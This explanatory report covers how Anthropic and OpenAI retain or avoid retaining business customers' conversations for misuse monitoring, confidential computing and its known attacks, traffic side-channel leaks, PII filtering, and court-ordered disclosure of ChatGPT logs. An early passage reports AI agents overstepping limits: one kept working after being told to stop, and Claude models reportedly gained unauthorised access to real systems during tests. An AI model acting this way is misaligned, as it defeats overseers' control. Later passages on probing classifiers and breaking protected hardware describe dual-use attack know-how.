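Storage also gives the monitoring software a record of normal use. The clinic from earlier sections has software that sends patients' letters all day. If a thief stole its API key and used it at night to look for weaknesses in other companies' networks, any one of those requests could have come from a security consultant. Comparing them with a month of letters about waiting times would show that they were unusual for the clinic. Anthropic lists stolen business credentials among the misuse it has seen, and considers this hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic.

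The same monitoring could catch AI agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps working after being told to stop. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those happened during cybersecurity tests, so retaining customers' data would not have revealed them, but an agent working for a customer could make the same mistake.

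### Objections to the rule

Anthropic reports that most of the businesses it consulted understood the value of keeping data for safety, but many found it difficult to use models that required it. They complained that the requirement kept them from using Anthropic's best models with sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5.

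Many of these companies had made promises to their own clients. When a business adds a vendor that stores its data, it may have to notify every client and amend its contracts. A law firm that had promised clients that no AI vendor would keep their documents could honour that promise only by staying on an older Claude model. Regulated businesses also have rules about who may see certain records, such as privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, and those rules don't allow access by Anthropic's reviewers, however few or careful they are.

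Customers also could not be sure how long their data would be stored. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic's original June version of the rule, gave the period as 30 days. In its list of Covered Models, as of November, Anthropic instead promises to keep prompts and responses for "at least 30 days" before deleting them automatically, unless a safety investigation or legal duty requires keeping them. This wording sets a minimum but no maximum. Anthropic probably means the same thing in both places, but a clinic that has to tell patients exactly how long a vendor keeps their letters needs an upper limit in its contract.

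The benefit of the rule is plausible, but Anthropic has published little evidence of its size. Its June notice and September announcement give no figures for how many attacks it found by comparing stored requests, how many of those the single-request checks had missed, or how many honest customers it flagged by mistake. Anthropic also doesn't explain why it chose 30 days over seven or ninety. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case is good evidence that such attacks happen but weaker evidence for the rule, because it doesn't show whether Anthropic needed 30 days of ZDR customers' data to catch them.

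Anthropic could also have kept scores without the text. It already keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers, and software could add up an account's scores over a month without storing any prompts. This would work for the calculation above. It would work less well against a new kind of attack, because a score reflects only what the software was checking for when the request arrived. If Anthropic keeps the text, it can search earlier requests for patterns it has since learned about.

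Another objection is that Anthropic approves each ZDR customer, so a criminal would find it easier to open a personal account, where Anthropic stores conversations anyway. This makes deliberate misuse by a ZDR customer less likely, but stolen keys, dishonest employees and faulty agents are still risks. Some ZDR customers also build products on Claude, and Anthropic has never checked the users of those products.

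### From August to November

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across a customer's requests while still offering ZDR. OpenAI did not name Anthropic but observed that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content.

A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the required data in their own cloud accounts (Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, together with Claude Fable 5.1. The company claimed that EFS could protect customers as well as zero retention does (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

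EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic temporarily gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic later extended this to Fable 5.2, which it designated a Covered Model on 9 November. The arrangement covers only a customer's own internal business applications, although Anthropic lets some companies that build products on Claude offer it to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement.

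The temporary arrangement weakens Anthropic's case a little. If 30 days of storage were essential to using these models safely, Anthropic would have taken a risk by waiving it for months. The company could reply that it chose the customers, kept checking individual requests, and kept the right to end the arrangement if it found misuse.

EFS entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and Kovacs (2026) described the beta the next day in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

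Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that the largest US banks belong to. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight of the center's members spent months working out who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data. Most of the other companies Anthropic names are also very large. Unsurprisingly, EFS suits organisations with their own cloud storage and security staff better than it suits a clinic.

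### How the replacement systems work

Under EFS, the prompts and responses go to the customer's own storage account with Amazon or Google. Anthropic calls these records Sealed Safety Data. Once they are stored there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy, according to Pogorelec. Amazon runs the safeguards itself on Bedrock, and Google does the same on the version of Claude it manages, so the data stays within their systems. As of late November, EFS did not yet support Microsoft Foundry.

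Customers who use Private Safety Processing with ZDR also have to provide their own storage. In August, OpenAI was developing another option, in which it would store the content itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

EFS customers can encrypt the records with their own keys, which stay in their own cloud accounts, as with OpenAI's customer-managed keys. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the cloud company logs each operation Anthropic performs with the key, so the customer can see when Anthropic used it.

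Anthropic's automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic and OpenAI also want to detect misuse that spans several accounts, which is harder when each customer holds its own records. If an attacker spread a project across the accounts of three companies, the software would have to compare data in three separate stores. Anthropic doesn't explain in its September announcement whether EFS can do this, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its August preview whether its system can.

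When Anthropic's software finds something, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer can collect it from its storage or through an API and import it into the software its security team uses for other alerts. The customer's staff then look up the conversation and decide what happened. If fully automated review is turned on, Anthropic's staff do not look at the conversation.

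The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives its category and severity and can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks the software made a mistake can send OpenAI the relevant records as part of an appeal. This arrangement lets OpenAI act even when the customer is the one misusing the model. However, OpenAI may restrict an account because of text that none of its staff have read, and a customer that cannot share the text, such as a law firm, may find it hard to prove that it did nothing wrong.

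Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, and it doesn't state in its September announcement whether it receives a copy. If it receives none, a customer could ignore every Safety Case. The checks on single requests would still apply, but Anthropic considers those insufficient.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store the data, read and write it, and move it out of the cloud. OpenAI gave no prices in its August preview. For most businesses, staff time would probably cost more than storage, because someone has to read the alerts and know how to respond. A clinic with no security team would take on work that Anthropic's reviewers previously did.

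The customer also loses some features. As of December, Anthropic does not accept new batch jobs under EFS or run sessions on its hosted service for AI agents. A customer that uses its own encryption key cannot ask a Covered Model to answer in a fixed format. This would affect the clinic if its software files each draft reply under set headings. EFS otherwise covers the same API features as ordinary ZDR, which excludes uploaded files and code execution.

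Under EFS, Anthropic also gives up using retained data to refine its classifiers, which it said in June that it needed to do, according to TechCentral.ie. It does not train models or classifiers on the data, so its software can check these customers' conversations for known patterns but cannot learn new ones from them.

### How can software read data that staff cannot?

Like the model, the monitoring software needs readable text, so encryption protects the conversations only before and after the software runs. The software uses the customer's key service to decrypt a set of records, holds the readable text in memory on a machine that somebody operates while it looks for patterns, and writes an alert.

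A vendor can use permissions to keep its staff from reading the text. It can run the software under an account that no employee can log in to, record every attempt to get access, and give engineers no tool that displays it. The vendor can also restrict what leaves the machine. If an alert can contain only a category and a severity, even faulty software can't put a patient's letter in it. These protections help, but the vendor could change them.

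Stronger methods rely on the hardware. In confidential computing, the processor keeps the text in a protected area designed to be unreadable to the machine's operator. Remote attestation lets that processor prove to an outsider which program it is running. The customer's key service could then release the key only to a program the customer has approved. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a privacy team at OpenAI, proposes combining these methods for safety monitoring. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that they give stronger guarantees than policy alone and can be audited, but names several difficulties, including software updates, appeals and incidents.

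Software updates are probably the hardest of these to handle. Attackers change their methods, so a vendor has to update its detection software often, and the customer has to approve each new version. Inspecting every version makes the defences fall behind, but customers who approve updates automatically are trusting the vendor again, because it could release a version that copies the text somewhere else.

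OpenAI has published a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing and a setup guide. Anthropic published a white paper on the security and privacy design of its retention and review alongside the June rule. A customer's security team should check these documents for where the software decrypts the records, who can change that software, and whether the customer would know about a change.

### OpenAI's right to withdraw zero data retention

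OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing in August as a way to "continue to offer ZDR". As of November, it also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, with prior written notice.

OpenAI can then move the customer to one of two arrangements. Under Private Retention, previously called "Eyes Off", automated systems can check the stored content, but people normally cannot read it. Under Safety Retention, staff can read content that the classifiers flag.

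OpenAI limits Safety Retention to cases of severe risk but sets no such condition for Private Retention, so it could move a customer there for any reason. It doesn't say how much notice it will give. The clinic would have time to switch to another model with a month's notice, but might not with only a day's.

Private Retention may also cover only some customer content. In a passage about one of its newer API features, OpenAI describes keeping flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, and it says this feature follows the same policy as its main one. Elsewhere in the same document, it says only that it will retain customer content, so a customer should assume that OpenAI keeps all of it.

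The move can affect other parts of a customer's setup. Neither arrangement covers image generation, audio transcription or embeddings, all of which can qualify for ZDR. OpenAI accepts either arrangement for customers who keep their data in its European region, but for regions such as the United Kingdom and Canada it lists only ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring. A British customer would need to ask whether it could still use its region after the move. Clinics that have signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum can still send patient data through eligible features under either arrangement.

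The difference between the two vendors is therefore smaller than it seemed in the summer. Anthropic announced a rule for all its customers, while OpenAI kept the power to impose a similar rule on individual customers. Anthropic's approach was more disruptive, but its customers could see which models the rule affected.

### What customers get in December 2026

The table shows the arrangements for business customers who want ZDR or an equivalent. It is based on Anthropic's documentation from November and December and OpenAI's from November. Customers who never had ZDR remain on the vendors' standard terms, and the new systems do not change the rules for personal accounts.

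| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations? | Can the vendor's staff read them? | Who can use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: standard terms for Covered Models | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Flagged content only | All commercial customers, for the Fable models |
| Anthropic: temporary ZDR on the Fable models | Nobody, with exceptions | Only under the exceptions | Eligible organisations, mainly for internal applications |
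| Anthropic: EFS | The customer | No | Eligible organisations, in public beta |
| OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | No, except images of suspected child abuse | Approved customers |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it, or for images of suspected child abuse | Customers that OpenAI notifies |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Yes, for flagged content | Customers that OpenAI notifies |

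OpenAI still lists ordinary ZDR, without customer storage, as a separate option.

Anthropic now calls its original arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". In its EFS documentation, "not stored" means that the customer stores the data and Anthropic does not. Popular AI, which covers AI run on people's own hardware, objects that moving a compulsory copy to the customer's cloud is different from having no copy. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out in September that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

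By the usual definition, EFS and Private Safety Processing count as zero data retention (ZDR), because ZDR is a promise about what the vendor stores. Someone who broke into Anthropic's storage would find no conversations from these customers. But a customer who bought ZDR so that no record would exist still has one in their own account. A hacker could steal it, a court could demand it, and software run by the vendor or the cloud company reads it.

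How much this matters depends on what the customer already keeps. The clinic has its patients' letters on file, so another copy in its own cloud account adds little risk if the clinic protects it properly. A software company that processes other businesses' documents and has promised to keep nothing would break that promise by keeping a copy. It could instead use an older Claude model under ordinary ZDR, or the temporary arrangement for as long as Anthropic offers it to such companies.

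It is also unclear whether Anthropic can keep flagged conversations under EFS. As of December, its documentation still says that it may keep them for up to two years "even with ZDR", and does not exclude EFS. That conflicts with the promise that only the customer holds the data and that Anthropic's staff cannot review it. Anthropic may have written the passage for the older arrangement, but a customer should have its contract state whether the exception applies to EFS.

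American clinics have a further problem, because Anthropic's health data agreement generally excludes beta features unless Anthropic lists them, and EFS is in beta. A clinic that wants to send patients' letters to Fable 5.2 should first ask Anthropic which configurations of Covered Models the agreement allows. By December the agreement was also available for Claude Platform on AWS and the Anthropic-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, so the clinic has more places to run the older models in the meantime.

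## Can a vendor be made unable to read the data?

A vendor can largely prevent itself from reading customers' messages, but no technique yet does this completely for a large model at normal speed. Apple, Google and Meta run some AI features on protected hardware meant to keep their staff from seeing the text. How well this works depends on the chipmakers, the software running on the hardware and who has physical access to it. Customers can also remove personal details before sending messages, although automatic filters miss some. Encrypted computation, in which the vendor never holds readable text, remains impractical for large models.

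### How confidential computing works

A model needs readable text while it runs, and the operator of an ordinary server can read anything in its memory. Confidential computing largely prevents this by running the model in a confidential virtual machine, a software-based computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the operator never sees. The operator can start and stop this machine but can read its memory only in encrypted form.

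Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes a working system in detail. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta cannot read them in transit. If a user wants a summary of unread messages, the phone has to send those messages to a model on Meta's servers without giving Meta a readable copy.

An AMD processor runs the virtual machine, and a small security processor built into it creates the key that encrypts the machine's memory. An NVIDIA graphics chip does most of the model's calculations. In confidential mode, the graphics chip shuts off connections that could let the operator inspect its memory, and it exchanges data with the virtual machine over an encrypted link. It does not encrypt its own memory, so Meta relies partly on the memory being in the same package as the chip.

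As the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a fingerprint of the machine's firmware and operating system, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of either. Each layer of software then checks the next, down to the program that handles messages.

The phone gets proof of that measurement through attestation. It sends the virtual machine a random number. The virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the security processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, the new public key and the random number. It signs with a key that is specific to that chip and certified by AMD. The phone can therefore check that a genuine AMD chip signed the report, that the report is new, and that the public key belongs to the machine with that fingerprint.

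Finally, the phone checks for Cloudflare's signature, which shows that Meta has registered this software in a log that Cloudflare keeps. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing. Otherwise, the phone and the virtual machine agree on a temporary key, which the phone uses to encrypt the messages it sends. If a Meta engineer secretly added a line of code that saved every message, the fingerprint would change. Meta would then have to register the altered program in the log, where researchers could find it, or phones would not connect.

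A customer's key service can run the same check before it releases the key to stored data.

Meta also tries to avoid knowing whose request it is handling. Another company, Fastly, removes the phone's network address from the request to set up a connection before passing it on. A dishonest insider therefore cannot easily steer a particular person to a compromised machine. For some features, the phone then connects directly, and Meta may see the address.

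These protections don't have to slow the model much. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype in which protected hardware added just under 1% to the response time of a fairly large model given long inputs. The prototype is an unaudited research demonstration.

### What the user still has to trust

Users who rely on attestation must trust the companies that make the chips. Meta regards its design as unable to prevent attacks that require the hardware makers' cooperation. NVIDIA's part is especially hard to check. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how its protection works because the system is proprietary and highly complex.

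Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is harmless. Someone still has to read its code, and the user has to trust the software that compares the fingerprints. In WhatsApp's case, Meta writes that software too. Users also depend on Cloudflare to keep the log honestly, because the log is a simple list without the mathematical structure that some public logs use to expose tampering.

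Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) shows how much can go wrong in the software. The security company examined Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the virtual machine loaded configuration files after computing the fingerprint, so an insider could have used those files to run other code while the attestation still looked valid. Meta now restricts what the files can contain.

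Another problem was that the signed report originally contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely to impersonate Meta's system. Meta fixed this by adding the random number described above. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and gave written reasons for leaving eight minor ones unfixed.

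Trail of Bits concluded that the faults came from how Meta built the system, not from the idea of protected hardware, and it expects other companies to make similar mistakes. A vendor's claim to use confidential computing is therefore weak evidence by itself that the vendor can't read the data, and a published audit that lists faults and fixes is much stronger evidence.

### Systems in use

The table draws on the companies' own documents, except where the text below names another source.

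| System | Models it serves | Who can check the software |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's models, the newest built with technology from Google's Gemini | Anyone can inspect the published programs; researchers in Apple's bounty scheme can test live machines |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Gemini | NCC Group reviewed most of it in 2025; the code for encrypted, attested sessions is open source |
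| Meta's Private Processing | Muse Spark | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible can inspect the programs, but not the models or their hidden instructions |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Models that Cohere hosts | Intel's attestation service checks the machine for the customer |

Apple offers the most to outside researchers. It launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres, and in June 2026 extended it to Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software, and its devices refuse any program it has not approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. When it announced the extension, Apple expected to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

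This arrangement splits control between Google, which houses the machines but cannot change the software, and Apple, which writes the software but does not run the data center. Users are safer than if one company did both, but Apple could still approve a bad program, and users would then depend on outsiders to notice it.

Google's *Private AI Compute* promises to let Google's AI features use its most capable Gemini models in the cloud. Google runs these models on its own chips, which it considers comparable to standard protected hardware. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system but did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based part. Leaving out the AMD-based part is important because several of the faults in Meta's system involved data that an untrusted host passed to an AMD-based virtual machine.

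Meta uses Private Processing for summaries, writing suggestions and WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. The model's name in the table comes from AI CERTs, a weaker source than Meta itself.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks for the same approach, but it is a design study, not a service customers can buy. Vendors also have their own reason to want such systems. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, a vendor could keep a model's weights encrypted until they reach the protected machine, which would make them harder to steal.

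Apple, Google and Meta describe systems that serve features in their own products. A clinic that wants its own software to send patients' letters needs a product sold to businesses, such as Cohere's AI models. Cohere uses Intel's service as an independent check, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. If a seller offers the clinic a confidential version of a frontier model, the clinic should ask whether it will receive the signed report and which fingerprint to compare it with, because without both it is relying on the seller's word.

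### Attacks on protected hardware

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that defeat protected hardware by placing a device between a server's memory module and its slot. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit a shortcut in memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Fixing this requires changes to the processor's design, so a software update is not enough.

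TEE.fail works against recent Intel and AMD servers, and researchers can build the device it requires for under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. It also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics chips, because that depends on the processor. On Intel machines, the attack can recover the key used to prove that a machine is genuine. Anyone with that key could forge the proof a customer's software relies on.

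Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker needs to install the device by hand and control the server's operating system. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres therefore resist such attacks better. Guards offer less protection against the vendor or its cloud company than against outsiders, because the operator controls both the building and the operating system. A dishonest operator would be in the best position to carry out the attack. Intel (2025) says its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind.

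If a vendor keeps a list of approved machines, an attacker would have to tamper with one of them inside the data centre. Without the list, the attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate the vendor's system anywhere. Apple's hardware record guards against this, and Meta publishes the identities of its approved machines in the outside log.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. Each chip derives its signing keys from a secret and the version numbers of its security software. The attack recovers that secret, so an attacker could produce a valid signature for an updated machine while running something else. Trail of Bits had recommended that Meta check a machine's update level against AMD's certificate, and this attack weakens that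 defence. The safest response is to refuse attestations from affected processors.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper may learn what a message is about even if nobody can read it. Chat services usually send an answer a few words at a time, as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each packet shows roughly how much text it holds, and the gaps between packets show how fast the text arrived. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record both.

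In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether software could recognise a conversation's topic from packet sizes and timing, using 28 commercial models. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations and tested it on 20 versions it had not seen.

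For 17 of the models, the best software scored above 97% on a scale where 100% means finding every target conversation with no false alarms. The paper's text gives the threshold as 98%, but its table supports 97%. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, and the best software scored between 71% and 84% on them.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target subject, the software could find a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 models. They warn that this extrapolates from limited data. For four models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the software tries to find half the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 background conversations would produce that drop, so the test was probably too small to detect rare mistakes.

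A test of that size would usually miss a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper watching 50,000 ordinary conversations and five about money laundering would catch one of the five and wrongly flag five ordinary ones. That is too unreliable to convict anyone but good enough to choose whom to watch. Seeing repeated conversations by the same person would make the guess more reliable.

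After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI began adding random-length filler to each piece of a streamed answer, and Microsoft did the same on Azure. Mistral and xAI also introduced protections, according to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025). On one Azure model, the filler lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Even this small drop could matter, because in the main test, when the software scored about 93% or less on a model, at least 95% of its alarms would have been false if it had tried to find a tenth of the rare conversations. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure impractical to exploit, but McDonald and Bar Or add that better attacks could change this.

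Sending words in larger groups also helped most of the models tested, and inserting fake packets helped somewhat but increased traffic two- to threefold. None of the fixes removed the leak completely. If the clinic's software files replies as drafts, it has a simpler option, which is to request the whole answer at once. An eavesdropper would then see only the total length and time, though those can still reveal something, such as which language a translation is in.

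Newer work suggests the pattern is hard to hide without deliberate protection. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. Their software identified which of six kinds of request a user had sent, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They ran the models on their own server, so they did not test the filler that commercial vendors now add. They also gave the software the six possibilities in advance, which a real eavesdropper would not have.

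Confidential computing does not hide the timing and size of traffic, because the packets still have to cross the network. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both among the remaining risks for its encrypted service. NCC Group found a timing leak in the part of Google's Private AI Compute that hides where requests come from, and the leak could unmask users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users creates a lot of noise, according to *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) from the security news site The Hacker News.

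The shared caches described earlier also leak information through timing, because a model answers faster when it can reuse work from an earlier prompt. McDonald and Bar Or cite work by Zheng and colleagues showing that an attacker can submit guesses and time the responses to learn other users' text, or its general meaning if the service also reuses answers to similar questions. Meta avoids this in Private Processing by discarding the cache when a request ends. This takes extra computation, because the model has to process the whole conversation again with each message.

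### Removing personal details before sending

A customer can reduce what a vendor learns without relying on the vendor's hardware. The clinic's software could replace the patient's name in a letter with a placeholder before sending the letter to the model, then put the name back into the draft reply on the clinic's own computer.

OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model for finding private details in text, on 22 April. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so the original text can stay on the customer's own computers. It labels each word fragment as ordinary text or as one of eight kinds of private information, such as names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. The customer's software then decides whether to delete or replace the private fragments.

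The table shows how much of the private information it caught in OpenAI's tests.

| Test material | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark of artificial text in six languages | 98.0% |
| Passwords and keys in program code | 96.5% |
| Artificial medical consultations and legal questions | 79.5% |
| The same, after further training on a tenth of the training examples | 96.0% |
| Short texts with a clue before the detail, such as "my phone number is" | 86.3% |
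| Short texts with no clue | 58.4% |

The medical and legal result is the most relevant to the clinic, and there the filter missed about a fifth of the private fragments. It also flagged a lot of text that was not labelled private, partly because the test's labels covered only details about the person asking the question. Further training on similar examples solved most of both problems, but the clinic would need its own labelled letters to do this.

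A filter that catches 98% of private fragments can still miss some in a long document. If a letter contained 30 such fragments and the errors were independent, the filter would catch all 30 in only about 55% of letters. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but one missed surname can be enough to identify a patient.

In the short texts with a clue, the filter caught 99.4% of names but only 41.4% of addresses. It also did worse when a writer gave a number a nickname early in a long conversation and revealed the number much later.

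Even a perfect filter would not solve the earlier problem that an uncommon operation and a date can identify a patient without a name. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to keep context that is not strongly tied to a person, since removing it would often make the text useless. The company warns that the tool does not guarantee anonymity and recommends human review for medical and legal work. For the clinic, the filter is most useful in addition to a good contract.

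### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, a vendor could run a model without seeing the text. Suppose a clinic wants a server to double the number 5 without learning it. The clinic adds a secret 1,000 and sends 1,005. The server doubles that and returns 2,010, and the clinic subtracts 2,000 to get 10. Homomorphic encryption does something similar with far stronger mathematics, letting a server add and multiply numbers it cannot read.

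Language models also need other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The server cannot do this to 1,005, because the encryption hides whether the original number is negative. It has to approximate the step with many additions and multiplications or involve the customer's computer partway through. A model repeats such steps an enormous number of times for every word, and each operation takes much more computation on encrypted numbers than on ordinary ones.

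*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, describes some problems of this kind as infeasible with current cryptography. It proposes using a capable model as the trusted intermediary instead, which again raises the question of who controls the machine the model runs on.

A zero-knowledge proof, a technique related to encrypted computation, can show that a particular model produced an answer. Generating the proof slows the model by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. At a slowdown of 1,000 times, a five-second reply would take 83 minutes. This is not an estimate of the clinic's waiting time, because the proof does a different job from encrypted computation. Slowdowns like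 these probably explain why Apple, Google and Meta all chose protected hardware.

### Detecting misuse without reading

A vendor that cannot read messages cannot easily tell when someone is using its model to plan an attack. Protected hardware partly solves this problem, because the vendor can run its safety software inside the same protected machine as the model. Privacy then depends on how much information the software sends out.

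Meta's models may classify users' requests, but Meta designed the system so that the company cannot see the results. It also hides the size of the traffic to the classifiers, because that could reveal the results. The software could therefore refuse a dangerous request, but Meta would not know which user to ban.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let out a limited alert. Attestation could make that limit checkable by proving that the approved program cannot send out anything else.

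Patterns across many requests are harder to detect. Meta's system keeps nothing after a session and is designed not to identify who sent each request, so it could not compare one night's requests from a stolen account with a month of the account's normal requests. A vendor could store an encrypted history that only the approved safety program can open, but it would then have to link requests to an account and keep a record that an attacker might unlock. This trade-off matters more for a model that can help break into computer networks than for one that summarizes messages.

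Users also need to know what the safety software looks for. If a vendor publishes its classifier, attackers can test requests against it until some get through. If it keeps the classifier secret, as Meta keeps its models, outsiders can confirm that the machine sends out only a fixed set of alerts, but they can't check what triggers them. A category labelled "serious misuse" could cover weapons or political protest. Letting an independent auditor test the classifier in confidence would be a reasonable compromise, though users would then have to trust the auditor.

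## How have stored conversations reached outsiders?

Outsiders have obtained stored conversations through lawsuits, search warrants and leaks. If a court approves a pending bankruptcy sale, the buyer will also receive users' chats from Character.AI, an AI companion service. In the largest transfer described here, judges in a New York copyright case ordered OpenAI to give its opponents tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

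### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to build AI models. Other news publishers later joined the case. During the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversations, which could show how often it repeats news articles to users. District Judge Sidney Stein presides over the case, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most disputes over evidence.

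In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to keep its chat logs. She refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that users' wishes and privacy laws around the world called for deletion. By May it still hadn't told her whether it would set those chats aside without a court order, and the publishers had sent her figures suggesting that it was deleting a lot of them.

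Wang's *Order* (2025), a preservation order dated 13 May, required OpenAI to keep and separate all chat logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so the order probably covered some chats that users had deleted in April.

If the clinic manager had deleted the patient's letter from a personal ChatGPT account that June, the chat would have disappeared from the manager's screen, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy for a lawsuit unrelated to the clinic.

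OpenAI told customers in June 2025 that the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with ZDR. Small businesses on the Team plan therefore had no more protection from the order than free users.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she declined within days because she thought it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate. In June Stein also told the company to continue, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). Some users tried to intervene to protect their chats, but Wang ruled that they were not parties to the lawsuit and could not object, TechRound reported.

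The two sides agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, explain that OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to more than 90 internet domains that the publishers had flagged.

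A chat that an American user deleted in July 2025 may therefore still exist. The passage from the October order that TechRound quotes includes no date for erasing the preserved chats.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times demanded 1.4 billion of them in May 2025, while the publishers say they originally asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million from the same period, with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

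In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the 20 million chats for the publishers' work and hand over only the matches, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers went back to court the next day, and on 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

The sample came only from personal accounts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the order did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu or Business, or API customers. Anderson Kill, a law firm, adds that the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats.

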